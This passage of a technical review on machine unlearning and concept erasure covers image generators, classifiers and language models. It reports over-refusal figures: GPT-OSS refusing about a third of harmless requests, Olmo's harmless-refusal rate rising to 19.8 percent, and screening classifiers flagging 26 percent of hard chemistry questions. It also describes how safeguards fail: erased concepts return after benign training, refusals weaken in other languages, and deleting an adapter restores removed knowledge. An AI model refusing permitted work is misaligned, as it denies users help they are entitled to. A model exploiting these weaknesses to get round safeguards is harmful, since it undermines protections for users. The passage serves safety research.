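The same reversal occurs in image classifiers trained to forget categories instead of single pictures. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed three classes at a time from a classifier. With NegGrad, a form of gradient ascent, accuracy on the first three classes rose from 16 percent after their removal to 69 percent after the next three were removed. With plain fine-tuning on the retained classes, accuracy on the removed ones stayed at zero, so sequential training doesn't always reverse earlier removals.

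The evidence on erased styles in image generators is also mixed. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) introduced a protocol that rechecks all earlier targets after each of six erasure requests. Some styles partly returned with SalUn, but no erased style reappeared in the example pictures that Cheng and colleagues generated with their own method.

Language models show smaller reversals. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tracks individual books as Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B unlearn others. At some later steps, the model's overlap with a book it had already unlearned rises again, even with SSU, the method the paper proposes.

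In other language-model experiments, later removals in a sequence were stronger or weaker than earlier ones. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the forgetting score for SimNPO rose from 0.56 to 1.00 over four requests to remove news articles, while knowledge of retained articles fell by 37 percent. Adding a term that keeps the forgotten material separate inside the network limited that loss to 3 percent, but with this term the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60. Part of SimNPO's apparent gain in forgetting may be damage to the model's general knowledge of news.

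### Erased concepts that return after other training

The gradient condition applies to any later training, including training that isn't meant to remove anything. A company that erases a celebrity from its image model and then teaches the model a new drawing style could accidentally reverse the erasure.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that erased concepts can return after well-intentioned training on pictures that don't contain them. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. Recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 4 to 39 percent when they had been erased with MACE, 14 to 95 percent with ESD and zero to 69 percent with EraseDiff. It stayed below 1 percent with UCE.

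UCE may be stable because it damages the model, since it left few permitted celebrities recognisable in Li and colleagues' test of the same size. But UCE was almost as stable with three erased objects, so damage is probably not the whole explanation. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's edit, which directly maps a name to a general category, is harder to reverse than fine-tuning.

With ESD, a longer erase set made erased concepts more likely to return, but it made no noticeable difference with the other six methods. So for most methods, the fragility seems to come from each erasure itself rather than from interference among erasures.

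Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the returns by overlap between the directions that represent the erased concept and those in which the new training moves the weights. They prove a version for a linear model, where the new training's gradient has a component in the erased directions of at least

2·√(1 − α)·√γ.

Here α is the share of the original image's variance that remains at a given denoising step, and γ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased concept. They conclude that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable, but the bound doesn't establish this, because γ is the overlap in the new training's worst-aligned direction. If the new training covers more directions than the erased concept does, at least one of them is perpendicular to the concept, so γ is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any return. A large component in the erased directions could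 also push the weights away from restoring the concept.

In language models, too, later training on harmless text can restore removed answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure contributes more to this than a shared subject. That could be a problem for retain sets such as TOFU's, where the permitted questions have the same form as the removed ones, although the pooled scores in the COP experiment show no return of removed answers.

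### Uneven coverage

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests in English may answer the same requests when they are made in another language. This gap counts as mutual weakening only if the English training made the model less safe in the other language than it was before. Otherwise, the training did not carry over to that language.

Comparisons of finished models can find gaps of either kind but can't distinguish between the two kinds. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested models on harmful requests in English, on translations into other languages, and on versions that refer to local groups, institutions or events. It also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless ones that the model refused. All figures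 except those for the English originals are averages over up to 60 languages.

| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

A test only in English would make Olmo look perfectly safe and Llama look worse than it is in other languages. GPT-OSS had almost no gaps but refused about a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels. Qwen had few gaps and refused few harmless requests in this set, but it refused 17 percent of those in a second set.

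Adding local references to attacks usually made them less successful, but it exposed different failures. When the wording stayed the same, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, yet of the harmful behaviours that got through in at least one version, fewer than half got through in both. A model can therefore have the same average safety on two versions of a test but fail on different behaviours in each.

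Coverage also varies by subject in image generators. When SAFREE erased all seven of Kil and colleagues' concepts together, no pictures from sexual prompts contained full violations, but 68 percent of those from shocking prompts did. The unedited model's rates were 28 and 85 percent, so part of the gap existed before any erasure.

Training can also strengthen prohibitions it doesn't directly cover. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on refusals and harmless answers in up to 44 languages, then used DPO on the models' own answers. Unsafe answers fell from 10.3 to 1.4 percent for Apertus-8B and from 21.5 to 2.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Safety improved about as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. This is evidence that training in some languages need not weaken refusals in others.

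Along with this gain, some models refused more harmless requests. Olmo-3-7B's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent, so some of its added safety may come from a general tendency to refuse, like the spillover from political refusals. Apertus-8B's rate fell from 10.3 to 6.3 percent, which a general tendency to refuse can't explain.

Training a model to refuse a request probably transfers more easily to other languages than to other subjects. A translated request for malware is still a request for malware, so a model that understands both languages can apply what it has learned. Learning to refuse malware teaches a model much less about which questions on self-harm it should answer. To find out whether adding a prohibition on malware weakens an existing one on self-harm advice, a developer would have to test the self-harm prohibition before and after the addition.

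## Keeping prohibitions in separate modules

If prohibitions interfere because they change the same weights, a developer could give each one its own weights and leave the original model alone. The usual tool is the low-rank adapter (LoRA) already seen in MACE. For an input x and a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

W·x + A·B·x,

where A and B are the adapter's two narrow matrices. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, an adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in A, eight rows in B) has 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent as many as W. The developer can store it in its own file and switch it on or off.

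Using adapters doesn't by itself keep prohibitions apart. MACE trains one adapter per target but merges them all into one matrix, SuPLoRA shares one adapter among related targets, and ETC routes thousands of targets through the same 16 experts. Keeping prohibitions apart requires keeping their adapters separate while the model is in use, and the system then needs a way to choose which adapters to switch on.

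### An adapter for each concept

A prompt for Mickey Mouse doesn't need the prohibitions on every other Disney character. Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *DYME*, build an erasure method for image generators on this observation. It has three steps:

1. The developer lists every concept that may need erasing and attaches a rank-8 adapter to the cross-attention layers for each.
2. Training teaches each adapter to leave its concept out of the picture, with two extra loss terms that push the adapters' effects apart.
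3. For each prompt, the system switches on only the adapters for the concepts it has to suppress. If there are several, each produces its own prediction of the noise to remove, and the system averages the predictions.

The extra terms are there because adapters for similar concepts tend to change a layer's output in similar directions. The first term measures each adapter's effect on the output for the training prompts and penalises high cosine similarity between two adapters' effects.

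The second term works on the weights, so it doesn't depend on the prompts. Let Mᵢ be the change that adapter i makes to the product of the layer's output and value matrices. The term penalises the size of

MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that when this sum is zero, the two effects are perpendicular for every prompt, provided the adapters don't change the attention pattern. The proof also requires both adapters to receive the same image features. Each adapter runs separately, so the features start to differ after the first edited layer, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the network.

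The main test uses CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images of 100 kinds of object and animal. The list of erased concepts grows from five to twenty, but each prompt names only one of them. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of images that still show the erased animal, averaged over the same five animals. The second is accuracy on 50 permitted concepts.

| Method | 5 erased | 10 erased | 15 erased | 20 erased |
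|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 8.0 / 78.3 | 8.8 / 46.6 | 8.5 / 38.2 | 3.1 / 14.7 |
| ESD | 13.6 / 67.1 | 5.9 / 35.5 | 2.5 / 10.8 | 0.8 / 5.2 |
| SalUn | 12.6 / 74.1 | 6.0 / 40.7 | 4.8 / 17.6 | 3.2 / 11.5 |
| SPM | 14.7 / 87.3 | 14.6 / 88.1 | 22.2 / 84.9 | 47.6 / 90.1 |
| DyME | 8.5 / 90.5 | 8.5 / 90.5 | 8.5 / 90.5 | 8.5 / 90.5 |

The unedited model shows the animals in 96.8 percent of images and scores 90.5 percent on permitted concepts. MACE loses 12 points on permitted concepts with five targets. If the losses added up, it would lose about 49 with twenty, but it loses 76. The extra loss may occur because the later targets are more damaging than the first five, or because Liu and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, which may not suit long lists. SPM, which adds rank-one changes to selected layers, shows dilution instead. It preserves permitted concepts at every list size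 but suppresses its targets much less well at twenty.

DyME's row is constant partly by design. There is one set of results for all four list sizes, and permitted accuracy equals the unedited model's because no adapter is active for permitted prompts. The test prompts all have the form "a photo of the beaver", so the prompt identifies exactly which adapter to use. The results show that separate adapters can avoid interference when the right adapter is always chosen, but they don't show how well a system could choose the adapter from ordinary prompts.

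### When several adapters are active

Interference can return when one prompt needs several adapters. When prompts named two targets, at least one was still visible in 2 percent of DyME's images, compared with 40 percent without the two extra loss terms. A single adapter fails in 8.5 percent of images on average, so two adapters that failed independently would leave a target visible in about 16 percent. The 40 percent rate suggests that adapters trained without the extra terms weaken one another, but the comparison is rough because the 8.5 percent rate comes from adapters trained with them.

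Averaging may contribute to the weakening. With two adapters active, each supplies half of the final prediction, and the dolphin adapter was never trained to remove beavers. Liu and colleagues still found that averaging worked better than merging the adapters or switching between them during generation, which left a target in 53 percent of images on average. Removing the loss term based on training prompts raised failures from 2 to 34.5 percent, while removing the term based on weights raised them only to 8.5 percent.

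Broad requests are harder still. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 characters grouped into 73 series and 27 brands, in which erasing one brand can require as many as 62 adapters at once. For the smallest brands, 6.5 percent of images still showed at least one forbidden character. That share rose to 51 percent for the largest brands, compared with 92 percent for the unedited model. Bigger brands have more forbidden characters that could appear, so some of this rise would occur even if the adapters did not interfere with each other.

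### One shared adapter and many detectors

O³ is a language-model method that chooses for itself when to apply its adapter. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, designed it for removal requests that arrive one after another, and it needs no retain set. All requests train a single shared adapter to give wrong answers or refusals, with a penalty of

‖Aₜ₋₁ᵀ·Aₜ‖²,

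where Aₜ₋₁ is the adapter's matrix A after the previous request and Aₜ is the matrix in training. The penalty is zero when every new column is perpendicular to every old one, so each request has to use directions that the last one left alone. It compares a request only with the one immediately before it, so nothing in the penalty stops the third request from reusing the first one's directions.

Each request to forget data gets its own detector, a smaller language model fitted to that data. The detector estimates how closely a new question resembles the data and returns a weight w. The system takes the highest weight from any detector and computes W·x + w·A·B·x, so a question unlike any of the forgotten data should get an answer close to the original model's.

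Gao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, two in each of five rounds. They compared O³ with SOPO, which also trains on refusals but changes the whole model and uses a more elaborate optimiser. From the first round to the fifth, accuracy on the authors to be forgotten rose from 13.0 to 17.0 percent with O³ and from 24.4 to 54.2 percent with SOPO. Accuracy on other invented authors fell from 85.7 to 85.2 percent with O³ and from 84.2 to 75.2 percent with SOPO. SOPO worsened more than O³ on both measures, even though it had a retain set.

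O³ did less well on a task that sorts customers' requests by intent. Accuracy on the categories the model was supposed to forget was 10 percent after the first removal, 51 percent after the second and 41 percent after the third. In later tests, Belieni and colleagues found that O³ removed little from one model and made another lose most of its utility.

The benefit of perpendicular directions depends on the task. With the penalty that encourages them, O³ kept 97.0 percent accuracy on retained categories in the intent task, compared with 21.8 percent without it. On science questions, the figures were 91.1 and 90.1 percent. Unlearning was less effective with a larger adapter. After four requests, accuracy on forgotten science questions was 8.3 percent with a rank of 16 and 46.7 percent with a rank of 128. If requests clashed because the adapter was too small, the larger one should have done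 better.

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues removed biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. They report that by the fourth request, two ordinary unlearning methods, SOPO and a simpler version called PO, had lost 20 percent on CommonsenseQA and 30 percent on OpenbookQA. These losses are hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, which gives PO 75.8 and 77.6 percent on the two sets after the same four requests, and SOPO 76.8 and 77.8 percent. O³, which they describe as nearly equal to the original model, scored 78.5 and 80.8 percent, so on these figures the ordinary methods lost only a few points. OpenbookQA also contains science questions, so it isn't a clean test of unrelated knowledge.

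### Are unrelated concepts independent?

Some researchers expect many prohibitions to coexist even in shared weights, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *HOSE* for a null-space method that edits an image generator's deeper layers more freely than its shallow ones. They expect the embeddings of unrelated concepts to overlap little, which would make the edits for those concepts relatively independent.

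The near-independence of random directions delays the capacity limit but doesn't remove it, because small overlaps add up. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04, and each contains on average 1/768 of the other's squared length. The space spanned by 100 random targets contains about 13 percent of a permitted concept's squared length, and 768 targets span the whole space.

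Real concepts aren't random directions, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that related ones may share directions and interact when erased together. HOSE's success with several targets may therefore depend on how much those targets overlap. Wei and colleagues erase nudity and violence together but never vary the number of targets, so their experiments don't settle the question.

Erasing even a single concept shows how hard it is to tell in advance which concepts are unrelated. After HOSE erased "tench", a kind of fish, detection of churches and of cassette players each fell by 11 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the edit also suppressed shared features such as repetitive textures. The scores mostly move in steps of 1/36, so each drop was probably about four pictures and could be partly chance.

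### Separate modules in a video generator

Modules can also be separate in depth. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, train a sparse autoencoder for each concept and search for the layer of a video generator's text encoder where that concept is easiest to tell apart from others. In one model the search chose block 2 for a springer spaniel, block 6 for a parachute and block 18 for nudity. At the chosen layer, the method subtracts the concept's features from the internal state h:

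h′ = h − γ·v,

where v is the part of h attributed to the concept and γ sets the strength. The share of frames showing nudity fell from 67.3 to 11.1 percent.

If two concepts had the same best layer, the simplest way to combine the edits would be to subtract both vectors, v₁ and v₂, but this would subtract their shared part twice. Placing the vectors at different depths wouldn't isolate them completely, because an edit at block 2 changes what block 18 receives. Xie and colleagues found a related problem with a single concept. When they intervened against nudity at the two best layers instead of one, it appeared in 30.1 percent of frames, and the videos matched their prompts less well. They attribute this to interference between the interventions. Two modules for the same concept may interfere more than modules for different concepts, so the result only suggests that longer lists of prohibitions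 could have this problem.

### What separation costs

Adapters are small, but the work of choosing and running them grows with the number of prohibitions. In DyME, every active adapter makes its own prediction at every denoising step, so a prompt with five targets needs about five times as many predictions as a prompt with one. Xie and colleagues' method takes about two hours to prepare each concept on one high-end graphics card, so a hundred concepts would take more than eight days.

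O³ adds 5.6 percent to the computation for each input and 11.6 percent to storage. Nearly all of this comes from detection, and every input must pass through every detector. If the reported figure covers one detector, a hundred would need more than five times as much computation as the language model. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that reusing the language model's internal representations could save about 95 percent of the extra computation.

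Detection is also least reliable where forbidden and permitted material overlap most. When O³'s detectors compared a forbidden question with a permitted one about world facts, they ranked the forbidden one as closer to the forgotten data at least 99 percent of the time. This fell to between 92.5 and 97.8 percent when the permitted question was about another invented author. Using a single cut-off to switch the adapter on or off also worked poorly. It left accuracy on science questions the model was meant to forget at 38.0 percent, compared with 9.3 percent when the adapter's strength varied with the weight.

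Separate modules leave the prohibited knowledge in the original model. O³ resists some attempts to bring it back. After further training on related science questions, accuracy on questions from the last removed subject rose from 14.0 to 17.7 percent with O³ and from 58.7 to 82.7 percent with PO. But anyone with the files can delete the adapter and recover the original model. Gao and colleagues argue that users of a hosted model already have to trust the company to run the unlearned version, and suggest cryptographic proofs that it does. Such a proof would reassure someone who only wants the model to stop repeating their address, but the company would still hold the address in the original model.

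### A classifier outside the model

A screening program is the most complete form of separation because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The harm to permitted use comes from the screen's mistakes and from the computation that screening adds to every request.

These mistakes can be very uneven. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report on screening programs that protect a language model against attacks, finds that the programs gave strong protection without refusing much ordinary user traffic. On harmless chemistry questions, they wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of those from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05 percent of those from GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. An average over ordinary traffic would hide most of the effect on chemists.

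Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. The researchers conclude that the high rate on hard chemistry is mainly due to the classifiers' limited ability. Zhang and colleagues did not find that size consistently helped in models trained to refuse. But a larger classifier needs more computation for every request, including the harmless majority.

None of these figures show whether adding categories makes a classifier less accurate, because the chemistry comparison varies the questions and the classifier's size, not the number of prohibited subjects. The effect probably depends on whether the categories share a classifier. If each category has its own, the categories don't interfere with each other and their errors can at most add up, as with Concept Pinpoint Eraser's separate gates. A single classifier trained on all twenty categories could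 do better by learning what harmless requests have in common. It could also do worse, because the categories share weights and training on a new one could shift the boundaries of the others.
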